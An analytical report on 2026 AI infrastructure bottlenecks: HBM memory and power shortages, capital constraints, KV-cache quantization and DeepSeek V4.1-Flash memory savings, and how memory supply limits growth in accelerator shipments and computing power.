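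Amazon's behavior suggests that both chips and power are scarce, although TechSpot reported in a headline that chips are easy to buy and power is not. A company would have little reason to spend billions on racks it can't switch on if it could easily get them later. 龙 (2026), in *媒体爆料：连亚马逊云都“缺电”*, cites the view that competition for Nvidia's GPUs forced Amazon to secure them before it had somewhere to put them.

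This stockpiling makes the memory shortage worse for everyone else. If a GB300 rack costs half of Bernstein's estimate for a Rubin rack, $3 billion buys about 660 racks, which together contain 13.7 million GB of HBM. That is more than Nvidia's reference site with 40,000 Rubin GPUs contains. Amazon stores only some of its racks, but each stored rack contains memory that a company with spare power could have used.

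### Losing a place in the queue

Some of Amazon's grid agreements have use-it-or-lose-it terms, so a project that misses a milestone may forfeit power that the utility had promised it. Amazon's cloud division tracks such cases on an internal dashboard called "Secured Power at Risk", according to 龙. Under terms like these, a shortage of servers could lead to a shortage of electricity, because a site whose servers arrive too late to use its power on time might have to apply again.

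A data center that is late can also lose its customers. The British startup Nscale has a $44.6 billion contract to provide computing to Anthropic. The contract gives Nscale "only limited relief" for supply-chain delays, Bryant reports, and Anthropic may be able to terminate it without liability if Nscale misses its delivery dates. Nscale would then owe money for a building and servers that had no customer. Either a missing transformer or a missing memory module could lead to this result.

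Buyers of on-site power systems commonly pay 10–15 percent in advance to reserve a place in the manufacturer's queue. If a buyer drops out, the manufacturer gives the slot to the next customer, so a developer that cancels because it can't get servers may have to start again behind several years of orders.

### Different limits at different sites

For the whole industry, the amount of computing in use depends on how well the chips match the power:

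GPUs running = sum over all sites of the smaller of (GPUs on hand, GPUs the site can power)

Suppose one company has power for 100,000 GPUs but can get only 60,000, while another has 100,000 GPUs but power for only 60,000. Together they have 160,000 GPUs and exactly enough power to run them, but only 120,000 are running. More memory would help only the first company, and more electricity only the second.

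The two companies could solve the problem by putting the second company's spare GPUs in the first company's building. This already happens to some extent. SpaceX, for example, rents out computing capacity at what Bryant calls astronomical rates. But a building designed for one kind of rack may not have the right cooling for another, and large companies may not want to depend on a competitor.

Rental prices confirm that working GPUs are scarce. In mid-October, renting a B200, a Blackwell chip, cost $6.01 an hour, about 40 percent more than at its low in January, according to an index that 龙 cites. But a rented GPU comes with both memory and electricity, so a shortage of either could explain the increase.

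BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, suggests that operators short of power replace older chips in existing data centers with Nvidia's newest models, which do more work with the same electricity. This avoids the need for a new grid connection but requires more HBM. A severe power shortage could therefore keep demand for memory high even if few new data centers opened.

### Has the answer changed since 2025?

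The tighter limit has changed little for the biggest companies. In the autumn of 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on the BG2 podcast that his problem was a lack of powered buildings rather than a lack of chips. Amazon's documents describe the same problem a year later. Prasad Kalyanaraman, who runs Amazon's AI infrastructure, told chief executive Andy Jassy in 2023 that the company's cloud division would be out of its capacity shortage before 2027. Amazon now expects demand to exceed its capacity in 2027 as well.

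During 2026, however, more executives began to complain about component shortages. Intel's Lip-Bu Tan said in September that projects were waiting for memory, and Lenovo's chief executive said supply was limiting the company's server sales. Intel and Lenovo sell to many companies smaller than Amazon.

On a September 2 call, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said, "We can ship significantly more," but he doubted that customers could deploy the chips on time. He said that unfinished buildings and the memory shortage could each cause delays (Millward, 2026, *Broadcom Q3 Results*). Tan expects to ship $350 billion of AI chips over two years to customers planning 30 GW of capacity, but he said that not all of that capacity would necessarily be running by then.

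Morgan Stanley's analysts were blunter in the autumn, writing that manufacturers were making more semiconductors than there were "places to put them". Nvidia seems to share some of that concern. It warns in its financial reports that shortages of land, power, buildings or capital could hurt its results (卜, 2026, *AI芯片越造越多，数据中心电却不够用*).

### Wafers, packaging and CPUs

Processor wafers are scarce too. TSMC makes the processors for Nvidia, AMD and most cloud companies. *'Remember his face'* (Shilov, 2026) describes a speech, reported in December, in which TSMC's leader, C.C. Wei, told customers he had no extra wafers for them. He then pointed to the heads of ASML, Lam Research and Applied Materials, who were also there, and blamed a shortage of their chipmaking tools. Wei was joking, but the problem may also affect memory, because the same three companies supply the DRAM makers. Late tools could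 slow new memory fabs even after the cleanrooms are finished.

There is less evidence about advanced packaging, which AMD listed only as one of several scarce inputs. Broadcom hopes a facility in Singapore will ease its substrate shortage in fiscal 2027.

CPUs are scarce too. Intel said in September that it could meet only 50 percent of its orders, according to *Intel, Broadcom CEOs flag AI industry challenges at financial event* (Deutscher, 2026). The shortage doesn't delay Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks, which contain Nvidia's own CPUs, but a data center also needs ordinary servers to support those racks.

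### Workers and local opposition

Construction also depends on workers, and Introl puts the US shortage of construction workers at 439,000. Bryant reports that top electricians are earning $750,000. Amazon is paying for housing in West Texas so that workers can live near a site for the two or three years it takes to build. Some builders now order large parts of a data center ready-made from factories, and so need fewer skilled workers on site.

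Estimates of the harm from local opposition vary widely. *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting* (Korolov, 2026) reports temporary bans on new data centers in many jurisdictions around the world. Introl counts 54 local bans in the US that have blocked or delayed $64 billion of projects. At the costs estimated earlier for a 100-megawatt site, $64 billion would pay for about 0.8 GW with servers or 1.9 GW without them. Either amount is small compared with the 190 GW that Sightline tracks.

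SemiAnalysis found that the bans it examined covered places where no data center had gone beyond an early stage of planning. Maine's governor vetoed what would have been the first statewide ban, and the state had less than 5 megawatts of data centers planned. Opposition can still badly damage an individual project, as it did in New Mexico.

### Hock Tan's case for capital

Hock Tan told a conference in Singapore on October 12 that Broadcom was overcoming its shortages of wafers and memory, and that capital would be the biggest constraint (Reuters, carried by KSL as *Broadcom CEO says biggest hurdle in AI-fuelled tech growth is capital*). Six weeks earlier, he had named memory as a possible cause of delay. In the broader version reported by 龙 in *英特尔和博通CEO同日警告：资本已成AI最大瓶颈*, Hock Tan said the industry had overcome shortages of memory, wafers and power one after another. At the same event, Lip-Bu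 Tan also named capital and its rising cost as the main challenge.

Hock Tan's claim about memory is more plausible for Broadcom than for the whole industry, because Broadcom is a large buyer that can reserve supply years ahead. Deutscher reports that even Tan did not expect the chip shortage to ease before 2028 or 2029. The memory makers expect 2027 to be worse than 2026.

His argument about capital has more support. Amazon expects to spend around $220 billion on capital projects in 2026. Its free cash flow, the money left after such spending, was negative $7.6 billion over the year to June, and Kalyanaraman expects it to stay negative for the next few years. Amazon has also been trying to sell about $8 billion of Nvidia chips to outside investors and rent them back. If even Amazon is trying to move expensive hardware off its balance sheet, smaller companies probably find the cost much harder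 to bear.

In late November the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system. Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds during the year. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and a recent deal involving the developer SB Energy fits that description. SB Energy has 8.8 GW of contracted projects, many for OpenAI, but no data center in operation. Nvidia, which wants to sell chips for those sites, is guaranteeing $105 billion of OpenAI's lease payments, according to 卜.

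But the Bank's warning is about what could happen if lenders lose confidence. Companies that can sell $300 billion of bonds in a year are not yet short of money. Intel sought $15 billion from investors in August and raised about $20 billion. Broadcom is seeking more than $50 billion to finance chips for OpenAI, so Tan knows firsthand how hard it is to raise such sums, but he also has a reason to want investors to take the problem seriously.

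Four days after Tan spoke, Rich Privorotsky of Goldman Sachs argued nearly the opposite, writing that too much capital was looking for too little computing that already had power. Both men could be right, because investors may compete to finance a site that has electricity, servers and a reliable tenant while refusing to lend to one that has none of these. A shortage of power or memory makes money harder to get because lenders have less reason to trust a site's opening date.

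High memory prices also directly reduce the capital left for other spending. TrendForce forecast in August that memory would take 68 percent of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2027. If it does, halving the price of memory would let these companies buy the same amount of it and more than double their spending on everything else. They would probably spend much of the extra money on more servers, which would need more electricity.

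## Can AI companies get by with less memory?

AI companies can serve many more people with the same memory, mainly by storing less data about each conversation. Models designed to do this from the start save the most memory. But developers have used some of the freed memory for bigger models and longer conversations, so better methods alone probably won't end the shortage in 2027.

### Storing numbers in fewer bits

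The simplest method is quantization, which rounds numbers so that they take up fewer bits. Models commonly use 16 bits for each weight and for each number in the KV cache, the stored record of a conversation. Using eight bits halves the memory. Using four cuts it to slightly more than a quarter, because a 4-bit number has only 16 possible values and small groups of numbers also need a shared scale. The Chinese company DeepSeek adds one 8-bit scale for every 16 numbers in its newest cache, which brings the total to 4.5 bits per number, a 3.6-fold saving.

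An 8-bit cache reduces quality very little. *Why Gated DeltaNet Survives 4-Bit Quantization* (2026) tested one on a model with 27 billion weights. Cache capacity grew 1.8–1.9 times, and no task score changed by more than the usual variation between runs. But rounding errors in the cache and the weights add up. On long texts, the 8-bit cache raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) by 0.13 in the 16-bit model and by 0.41 in a version that already had 4-bit weights. Better-chosen scaling factors removed most of that increase.

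The extra capacity also speeds up the answer-writing part of reinforcement learning. In *FP8-RL* (2026), an 8-bit cache let a model with 8 billion weights generate answers 38 percent faster, with almost the same accuracy. The 16-bit cache kept running out of space, which forced the system to interrupt answers and repeat work.

Whether a 4-bit cache helps depends on the software and the chip. *FlagRot* (2026) measured the total output of 256 AI agents sharing one Nvidia chip, either an H200 or the slower H20. Some of its figures come from separate runs of the same test.

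| KV cache | Tokens per second, H200 | Tokens per second, H20 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 637 | 134 |
| 8-bit, fastest version | 2,197 | 994 |
| 4-bit, built into the vLLM serving software | 577 | 320 |
| 4-bit, *FlagRot*'s fastest version | 2,398 | 852 |

Moving from 16 to 8 bits more than tripled output. Going down to 4 bits added at most 9 percent on the H200 and reduced output on the H20.

The best-known method for going below 8 bits is Google's TurboQuant. *A First Comprehensive Study of TurboQuant*, by Kurtić, Goin and Marques, explains that the method stores the cache in 3–4 bits but converts the numbers back to 16 bits before using them. That conversion takes time. According to daily.dev's summary of the study, the versions that compressed the most lost up to 20 points on reasoning tests, while an 8-bit cache doubled capacity with negligible loss. vLLM still treats 8 bits as the default.

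TurboQuant does much better when memory is the main problem. AMD tested it with 32 users who each had a long conversation history. An 8-bit cache kept overflowing, so the chips spent most of their time reprocessing old text. TurboQuant raised total throughput by 63 percent. *UltraQuant* (2026) reduced the conversion overhead on AMD's MI355X, where its 4-bit cache matched the speed of an 8-bit one in half the space.

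Developers are also moving to 4-bit weights. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training with the weights already rounded to 4 bits, so that the model learns to compensate for the rounding errors. Nvidia's Elmeleegy (2026) writes in *More Performance From Every Byte* that Meta and several smaller developers have released 4-bit versions of their models.

### Keeping less of each conversation

In an older model such as Llama-3-70B, every layer stores its own record of every token. Newer designs reduce the number of layers that keep a record, the number of tokens they record separately, or the size of each record. The 27-billion-weight model above keeps a KV cache in only 16 of its 64 layers.

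*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) combines all three reductions. The model has 40 layers. The first two keep only the latest 128 tokens, and the other 38 share four stored caches. Three of those caches hold one entry for every two tokens, and the fourth holds one for every token:

3 × 1/2 + 1 = 2.5 entries per token

Each entry contains 512 numbers, which take 288 bytes including their scales. A smaller key that the model uses to search its history takes another 68 bytes, for a total of 356 bytes.

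| | Entries per token | Bytes per entry | Bytes per token | One million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80 | 4,096 | 327,680 | 328 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2.5 | 356 | 890 | 0.89 GB |

DeepSeek's cache is 368 times smaller. Every layer also keeps the latest 128 tokens in full, but that adds only about 3 MB per conversation. For each new token, the model uses the small keys to pick out the 512 entries that seem most relevant instead of reading the whole cache, so it needs less bandwidth as well as less capacity.

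A model that selects cache entries may pick the wrong ones. DeepSeek found no systematic loss of ability in its own tests but warns that selection errors could hurt the model in untested cases. Developers also have to train a model to select entries, whereas an operator can quantize the cache of an existing model.

### Did DeepSeek cut its HBM use to a quarter?

DeepSeek (2026) announced on September 10 that V4.1-Flash's KV cache, which holds data for each conversation, needs a quarter of the HBM and an eighth of the SSD storage that the previous generation's did. These reductions apply only to the cache, and the model as a whole can need more HBM than its predecessor.

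Some news reports left out the words "KV cache". 理財周刊 reported in *記憶體太貴逼AI業者省著用！DeepSeek把HBM需求砍至1/4 產業掀起「省記憶體革命」* (2026) that a single model now needs 75 percent less HBM. The headline of Ferreira's *Deepseek's latest AI model is smarter than ever* (2026) likewise describes the model as using "only one-quarter of the HBM".

The technical paper compares the new model's cache size per token with that of V4-Flash, the previous small model. V4-Flash needed about 3.4 GB for a million tokens, according to three.dev's *How the memory for a million tokens shrank 150,000 times* (2026), so the new model's 0.89 GB is about a quarter as much. But the new model has 552 billion main weights, up from 284 billion. At half a byte per weight, they take up 276 GB instead of 142 GB. The table shows the HBM that one copy of each model would need.

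| Conversations of a million tokens | V4-Flash | V4.1-Flash | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 145 GB | 277 GB | 91% more |
| 50 | 312 GB | 321 GB | 3% more |
| 500 | 1,842 GB | 721 GB | 61% less |
| 5,000 | 17,142 GB | 4,726 GB | 72% less |

The reported saving is therefore close to correct for a busy service that keeps thousands of long conversations open, but wrong for a company running a private copy for a few employees. A service with shorter conversations needs proportionally more of them to break even.

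V4.1-Flash also has 196 billion weights in lookup tables, which DeepSeek keeps in the server's ordinary memory when serving users. At one byte each, these need 196 GB of DRAM, which would cost about $4,100 at the US retail price of DDR5.

The SSD figure combines two changes. The part of the cache that covers the whole conversation shrank to a quarter of its former size, and DeepSeek stopped saving the part that covers the latest tokens on SSDs, where it had taken up nearly half the space. DeepSeek now keeps the latest-token data for a few minutes in a pool that uses 10 percent of each server's DRAM, so some of the SSD saving depends on DRAM, which is scarcer. If the data has expired, the model rebuilds an approximation from the last 128 tokens. DeepSeek says this barely affects the answers.

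The model improved despite the smaller cache. V4.1-Flash solved 74 percent of the tasks in a software engineering test, compared with 54 percent for V4-Flash. But DeepSeek also changed the training data and nearly doubled the number of weights, so the comparison can't show how much the smaller cache lowers quality.

### Using only some of the weights

V4.1-Flash, a mixture-of-experts model, uses only 16 billion of its 552 billion weights to generate each token. Generating a token for a single user therefore requires reading about 8 GB of weights instead of 276 GB. This reduces the memory bandwidth needed, but all 276 GB must still fit in memory.

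The bandwidth saving also shrinks when the model processes many users' tokens in the same step. Each layer has 384 experts and uses six per token. With random selection, tokens from 100 users, one each, would together use about 79 percent of a layer's experts.

A developer can save memory capacity by making the whole model smaller, but a smaller model tends to answer fewer factual questions correctly. Before its final training, V4.1-Flash scored 42 percent on a test of factual recall. DeepSeek's larger V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion weights, scored 55 percent. The two scored about the same on many reasoning and coding tests.

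### Moving idle data out of HBM

While an AI agent is paused, its cache can be stored in cheaper memory. Elmeleegy describes Nvidia software that moves idle caches to shared flash storage and brings them back before the GPU needs them. In *4-bit KV Caching in LMCache*, Rana, Bao and colleagues (2026) moved a 4-bit cache from an AMD accelerator to the CPU's DRAM and back without changing any bits.

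Moving a cache takes time but doesn't reduce quality, and a smaller cache moves faster. At 400,000 tokens, Llama-3-70B's cache would be 131 GB, and a drive that reads 10 GB per second would take 13 seconds to read it. The same drive would read V4.1-Flash's cache in 0.04 seconds. DeepSeek keeps these caches for at least 72 hours.

Nvidia argues that such methods matter more than adding HBM. By Elmeleegy's figures, HBM per GPU rose only about 3 percent from Blackwell Ultra to Rubin, while output per dollar on a test of AI agents rose up to 30-fold. Rubin also has a faster processor and higher memory bandwidth, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from saving memory. Nvidia also has a reason to play down memory capacity, because it is reportedly testing less memory for Rubin Ultra.

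### Chips that use less HBM or none

The hardware alternatives to HBM each suit only part of the work, and most of them need DRAM or another scarce input.

| Alternative | Work it suits | Main drawback | Availability | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip SRAM | Very fast answers | Tiny capacity per chip | Cerebras systems on sale; Nvidia's Groq 3 LPU presented in March 2026 | Processor wafers, often some DRAM |
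| LPDDR5X | Idle caches, smaller models | Low bandwidth | In Vera Rubin racks | DRAM wafers |
| Pooled memory | Search indexes, cache overflow | Slower access, new software | Add-on modules exist; large shared pools are at an early stage | DRAM wafers, but fewer |
| High-bandwidth flash | Weights that rarely change | Slow writing, limited lifetime | Samples planned for late 2026 | Flash wafers |

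SRAM, the memory built into a processor, is much faster than DRAM but takes far more silicon per bit. Nvidia got its SRAM design from the chip company Groq in a $20 billion deal, according to TechInsights' *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026). The resulting chip, the Groq 3 LPU, has 500 MB of SRAM, according to Ken Huang's *Memory Technology for Agentic AI Workloads* (2026). A rack of 256 chips has 40,000 TB/s of bandwidth, more than 25 times the memory bandwidth of a Rubin rack, but its 128 GB of SRAM is less than 1 percent of the Rubin rack's HBM capacity.

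The main weights of V4.1-Flash would fill 552 of these chips, or more than two racks, though they would fit, barely, on one Rubin GPU. An operator would need to charge a high price for fast answers to justify that much hardware. Nvidia's racks also contain DDR5 for larger workloads, so they don't avoid DRAM entirely.

Cerebras makes each chip from a whole wafer. Its WSE-3, released in 2024, has 44 GB of SRAM, so holding the same weights would take seven chips. TSMC makes these chips and has no spare wafers for its customers.

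LPDDR5X saves silicon only when an operator needs capacity rather than speed. By Ma and Patterson's figures, matching the bandwidth of one 48 GB HBM4 stack would take 32 LPDDR5 modules, which together hold 512 GB. If LPDDR takes a third as much silicon per gigabyte as HBM, those modules would use about three and a half times as much silicon as the stack. An idle cache needs only capacity, so storing it in LPDDR would take a third as much silicon as storing it in HBM. Ken Huang reports Micron's claim that storing caches in its newest SOCAMM modules more than halves the time to the first token of an answer in long conversations.

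GDDR7 is an option for prefill chips such as the Rubin CPX, but it still needs DRAM wafers.

Pooled memory reduces waste by letting several servers share the same DRAM over a connection called CXL. Suppose ten servers each normally use 500 GB but sometimes need 1,000. If each has its own memory, they need 10,000 GB in total. If no more than three reach their peak at once, a shared pool of 6,500 GB is enough, which saves about $73,500 at the retail price of DDR5. The connection is too slow for the pool to replace HBM beside a processor, and software has to separate data that needs faster access from data that can be stored in the pool.

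High-bandwidth flash would stack flash chips much as HBM stacks DRAM. Ma and Patterson suggest it could offer ten times HBM's capacity at similar bandwidth. Flash wears out with repeated writing, so it suits a model's weights better than a constantly changing cache. Sandisk said in 2025 that it planned to ship samples in the second half of 2026, and that test versions of the first AI chips to use the technology would follow in early 2027. High-bandwidth flash has no market price yet. It could help companies get around the DRAM shortage, since TrendForce expects flash to be in oversupply in 2027.

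### Does cheaper AI use less memory?

Investors have twice treated memory savings as a threat to memory makers. Micron's shares fell 3 percent within hours of Google's March blog post about TurboQuant, according to The Next Web's *Google’s new compression algorithm cut memory stocks within hours of publication* (2026). On September 11, the day after DeepSeek's release, Samsung's shares fell 3.5 percent and SK Hynix's fell 2.2 percent. 葉's *AI模型稱節省記憶體 三星、SK海力士股價應聲下跌* (2026) notes that weak American technology shares, rising bond yields and higher oil prices also hurt the market that day.

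The usual reply is the Jevons paradox, named after an economist who observed that more efficient steam engines increased Britain's use of coal. Wccftech's *Here Is The Unvarnished Truth About Google’s TurboQuant* applies it to memory and adds that TurboQuant doesn't shrink a model's weights. *The Demand Destroyer* reports a similar argument from Morgan Stanley, that the same hardware could support conversations four to eight times longer. *The Demand Destroyer* accepts that total memory use may rise, but argues that this doesn't determine which companies would profit.

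The size of the rebound needed is easy to calculate:

Total memory = memory per user × number of users

If caches fill half of an operator's HBM and then shrink to a quarter of their size, the operator needs 37.5 percent less HBM. A 60 percent increase in users would cancel that saving, as would a smaller increase if conversations also got longer.

DeepSeek's products show part of this rebound. Its cache per token has shrunk 437-fold since its first model, yet the shortage began during the same years. With V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek reduced the memory needed for the cache but nearly doubled the weights. It also cut prices and said the model lets it "serve more users at a lower cost". Agents add to demand because they can use up to 15 times as many tokens as earlier AI applications, by Nvidia's estimate.

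Memory prices also kept rising after Google's post. Server DRAM contract prices rose 53–58 percent in the second quarter, according to TrendForce data cited by 理財周刊. This is only weak evidence of a rebound, because few operators could have adopted TurboQuant that quickly.

There is also some evidence of real savings. On September 14, DeepSeek began sending all V4-Pro requests to V4.1-Flash, which cuts the weights in each copy of the model by about two-thirds. The change will last only until DeepSeek releases a new Pro model. TrendForce also found server buyers choosing smaller memory modules in September, but they were responding to high prices. When some cloud companies later cut their DRAM orders, other buyers took the supply.

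A 37.5 percent saving would let the same HBM support 60 percent more users, about as much as TrendForce expects HBM supply to grow in 2027. The whole industry is unlikely to save that much in one year, because many operators already use 8-bit caches and the largest reductions require new models. But if a lack of money or electricity stopped AI use from growing, the same savings would let companies serve their users with chips they already own. Memory orders could then fall just as the new fabs opened.

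## How much does memory limit total AI computing power?

Memory limits how many accelerators the industry can build, but total computing power can grow much faster than the memory supply. TrendForce expects HBM supply to grow by 50–60 percent in 2027. The raw computing power of the accelerators sold that year could still be triple that of those sold in 2026, because Rubin does far more calculations per gigabyte of memory than Blackwell. Memory bandwidth would grow less, so the amount of text the new chips can generate would probably not triple.

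### How many accelerators?

When HBM is the binding limit, the number of accelerators follows from one division:

Accelerators shipped = HBM supplied to them ÷ HBM per accelerator

The table shows how many accelerators the industry could make in 2027 for every 100 it made in 2026, assuming the average 2026 accelerator has 288 GB of memory, like Nvidia's B300 and Rubin. Nvidia has reportedly considered the other memory sizes in the table for Rubin Ultra.

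| HBM per accelerator in 2027 | With 50% more HBM | With 60% more HBM |
|---|---|---|
| 384 GB | 113 | 120 |
| 288 GB | 150 | 160 |
| 256 GB | 169 | 180 |
| 192 GB | 225 | 240 |

The number of chips that can be built depends far more on the memory size chosen for each chip than on the uncertainty about HBM supply. Cutting memory from 384 to 192 GB per chip doubles the number of chips, while increasing HBM supply by 60 percent instead of 50 percent raises it by only 7 percent.

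The 192 GB row is probably out of reach, because the industry would also need more than twice as many processor dies and packages. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, uses industry estimates that TSMC's advanced packaging capacity grew from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025, a little less than double. If packaging capacity grew at the same rate in 2027, it would run out before the HBM did.

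In the model, every accelerator has the same amount of memory, but Amazon's Trainium3 has 144 GB and AMD's MI455X has 432 GB. Shifting HBM between buyers can therefore change the number of chips even if no designs change. Suppose 20 percent of the HBM goes to 192 GB chips in 2026 and 30 percent in 2027, with the rest going to 288 GB chips. If supply grows by 55 percent, the number of accelerators grows by 62 percent.

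The model also ignores stockpiles and memory speed, so it counts a stack that is too slow for Rubin the same as a fast one. The delay between making memory and selling the finished chips matters less. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers need HBM at least eight weeks before an accelerator ships, so some of the memory made in late 2027 will go into chips sold in 2028. But some 2026 memory also goes into 2027 chips, so the delay hardly changes the growth rate unless supply jumps suddenly.

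### More calculations per gigabyte

Total computing power depends on the speed of each chip as well as the number of chips:

Computing power shipped = HBM supplied × operations per second per gigabyte

A B300 and a Rubin both carry 288 GB, but Rubin's rated training speed is 3.5 times Blackwell's and its bandwidth is 2.4 times as high. Replacing one with the other adds computing power without using any more HBM. Suppose Rubins make up 20 percent of accelerators in 2026 and 80 percent in 2027, and B300s make up the rest. With 50–60 percent more HBM, the totals for newly shipped chips would grow as follows:

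| | 2027 compared with 2026 |
|---|---|
| Memory capacity | 1.5–1.6 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.5–2.7 times |
| Computing speed | 3.0–3.2 times |

The shares are illustrative, and a slower changeover to Rubin would reduce the last two figures. But computing power already outgrew memory in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that 2.7 times as much computing power was installed that year as in 2024. Over the same period, the HBM market grew from $18 billion to $35 billion, a factor of 1.9, according to Micron estimates that Epoch AI uses in its supply calculations. HBM's price per gigabyte also rose, so the amount of memory probably grew by less than that.

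### What a count of operations leaves out

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures computing power in H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia chip most widely used in 2023 and 2024. It divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. Google's Ironwood TPU, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s. Epoch AI calls this an imperfect proxy because real performance can differ from the specification.

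Memory is one reason for the difference. Nvidia's H200 has the same processor as the H100, so both chips count as one H100-equivalent, but the H200 has 76 percent more memory, which is also faster. It delivers up to 1.9 times the throughput on a Llama model with 70 billion weights, according to *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an article from the venture capital firm Wing. That figure presumably comes from a favorable test, but it shows how much output can change while the count of operations stays the same.

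A Rubin Ultra with 192 GB of memory would add as many H100-equivalents to the world total as one with 384 GB and the same processor, but it could hold only half as many model weights and conversations. If Nvidia used the memory this saved to build more of the 192 GB version, the total would rise sharply and overstate the gain for anyone running large models.

The performance loss depends on how operators use the chips. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) models the trade-off between the cost per token and the speed at which each user receives tokens. The model includes limits on arithmetic, memory bandwidth and the network, and searches for the best number of users per batch and the best way to split the work among chips. Scarce bandwidth most affects services that promise fast answers to a few users, and has less effect on those that can accept slower answers and larger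 batches.

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents has so far grown faster than its computing capacity measured in operations alone, at 4.6-fold in a year compared with 2.6-fold. The 4.6-fold figure comes from an index that Epoch AI introduced in November 2026, which also accounts for memory and the connections between chips.

That is strong evidence that the memory shortage has not yet made new accelerators much less useful. In 2025 and early 2026, Nvidia sold chips with more memory than their predecessors, in racks that linked 72 of them. The reported cuts to Rubin Ultra would affect chips that don't ship until 2027, so the index may grow more slowly then.

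### How fast has computing power grown?

Epoch AI finds that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew about sixfold, as Nvidia's H100 met the sudden demand after ChatGPT. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant. The figures include no Rubin GPUs, because Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales through the quarter that ended in July 2026.

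These figures measure new chips. The total stock of computing power tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put it at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. By the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone was shipping TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s per quarter.

Those TPU shipments show how fast one buyer can grow during a shortage. Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the quarter, about 65 percent more than in the previous quarter, and the total computing power shipped doubled. If all the TPUs had Ironwood's 192 GB, they held about 154 million GB of HBM, as much as 530,000 Rubin GPUs. TPU shipments grew by a larger percentage in one quarter than TrendForce expects total HBM supply to grow in all of 2027. Google and Broadcom must have had memory in stock, received a larger share of the supply, or both.

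The combined memory bandwidth of AI chips shipped since 2022 has also grown 4.1-fold a year, reaching 70 million TB/s, according to Epoch AI. Matching that total would take 3.6 million Rubins. AMD's planned deployments for 2027 could add another 28 million TB/s if they amount to 1.2 million MI455Xs.

Epoch AI calculated total bandwidth by multiplying each chip's specified bandwidth by its estimated shipments. Nvidia reports H100 and H200 sales together, so Epoch AI had to estimate when buyers switched to the H200. It estimates that the total is 68–75 million TB/s and is growing 4.0–4.5x per year. The ranges reflect uncertainty about which versions of each chip companies bought. The total covers chips shipped, including any still in a warehouse.

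Epoch AI estimates that total computing power grew about 3.3-fold a year over roughly the same period, compared with 4.1-fold for bandwidth. This seems to contradict the evidence that computing speed is growing faster than bandwidth. One possible explanation is the switch from the H100 to the H200, which added bandwidth but no computing power. The two estimates may also cover slightly different periods, so the difference between them is only weak evidence that bandwidth grew faster. Still, they give no sign that the world's AI chips were running short of bandwidth relative to their computing speed before Rubin.

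### Nvidia keeps growing

Nvidia played down the HBM shortage in the summer. *Nvidia shrugs off HBM shortage, bets on AI infrastructure* (Liang, 2026) reported in July that Jensen Huang said growth was still accelerating, even with quarterly revenue near $100 billion.

The results since July support much of Huang's optimism. In the quarter to October 25, NVIDIA's data-center revenue was $107.6 billion, 110 percent more than a year earlier. Total revenue rose 20 percent from the previous quarter.

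Nvidia's forecast doesn't show growth accelerating, though. The company expects revenue of $130 billion for the quarter to January, 12 percent more than in the quarter before. But that quarter has an extra week, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), so revenue per week would rise only 4 percent, from $8.9 billion to $9.3 billion. Nvidia may be forecasting cautiously, and it assumes no sales of data-center processors to China.

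Nvidia raised its revenue growth forecast for the fiscal year ending in January 2028 from 70 to 75 percent, according to *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026). Finance chief Colette Kress repeated the new figure on December 1 and said demand still exceeded supply, according to *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang’s Return* (EconoTimes, 2026).

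That forecast fits the expected memory supply surprisingly well. Nvidia's systems will cost over 15 percent more from early 2027, so part of the extra revenue will come from higher prices:

1.75 ÷ 1.15 = 1.52

To reach its forecast, Nvidia would need to ship about 52 percent more hardware, close to the 50–60 percent growth that TrendForce expects in HBM. The match may be partly coincidence, because Nvidia also sells networking equipment and a Rubin probably costs more than a Blackwell even without the price increase, so the company could reach its forecast with fewer additional GPUs.

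Nvidia's growth is a poor guide to how much memory other companies can get. Its share of the world's HBM rose from roughly 45 percent in early 2024 to over 75 percent at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). A company whose share is growing can expand faster than the total supply, while its competitors expand more slowly or not at all. Nvidia's total supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the October quarter, so it is still reserving parts far ahead. If the $279 billion included the $160 billion of memory commitments Nvidia reported in August, more than half of it was for memory.

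### How much has the shortage cost?

No research group appears to have published an estimate of the total computing power lost to the memory shortage. The closest is KeyBanc's estimate that a lack of HBM would cut Nvidia's 2026 production of Rubins from 2 million to 1.5 million. If Nvidia replaced each of the 500,000 missing Rubins with a Blackwell, each replacement would lose 2.5 Blackwells' worth of computing speed, for a total loss equal to 1.25 million Blackwells. By comparison, Epoch AI counted 3.4 million Blackwell GPUs in Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems at the end of 2025.

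That conversion probably overstates the effect of the shortage, because Rubin's delay had other causes too, and much of the trouble with HBM4 was its speed rather than its supply.

A better estimate would compare actual output with what the next-scarcest input would have allowed:

Accelerators lost = number the next limit allows − number actually made

Suppose the industry has enough HBM for 100 accelerators, packaging for 120 and processor wafers for 150. Ending the HBM shortage would add 20 accelerators before packaging became the limit.

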